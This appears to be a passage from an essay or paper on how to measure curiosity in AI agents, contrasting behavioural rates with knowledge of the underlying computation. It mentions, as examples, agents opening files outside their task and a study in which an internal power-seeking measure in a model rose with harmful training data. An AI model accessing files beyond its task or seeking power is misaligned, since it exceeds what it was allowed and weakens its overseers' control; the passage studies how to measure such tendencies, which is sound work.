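Curiosity under this definition differs from novelty-seeking. An agent could prefer unfamiliar rooms simply because they are unfamiliar, without predicting anything about them. A frozen agent might explore one maze after another efficiently but lose everything it learned whenever its memory was cleared. Both could have a strong exploratory disposition, but neither would be curious in this sense.

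The alternative is to measure a model's disposition, which Kaplan defines as its stable tendencies to behave in particular ways. An operator who needs to know how often an agent will open files outside its task can use a measured rate without knowing what produces it. Outsiders can also measure behaviour in any model they can query, including commercial ones whose weights are secret. This approach is more useful for predicting what an agent will do under conditions like those of the test.

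Knowing which computation drives exploration is more useful when conditions change. Suppose two agents each open 30 unfamiliar files per session. One opens files because it expects to learn to predict their contents, and the other has a habit of opening any file with an unfamiliar name. If both move to a system where every file is encrypted, the first should stop once it discovers there is nothing it can learn, while the second will keep going, a difference that no one could predict from their earlier rates alone.

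Evidence from inside a network can mislead too. In Kaplan's study, an internal measure of power-seeking rose steadily with the share of harmful training data, even where the model's answers with reasoning turned on hardly changed. But training on correct advice alone had already moved the measure, by about twice as much as adding harmful content then did, without making the model's answers any less acceptable. An internal signal therefore needs the same kind of control as a behavioural one before it can support a claim about curiosity.
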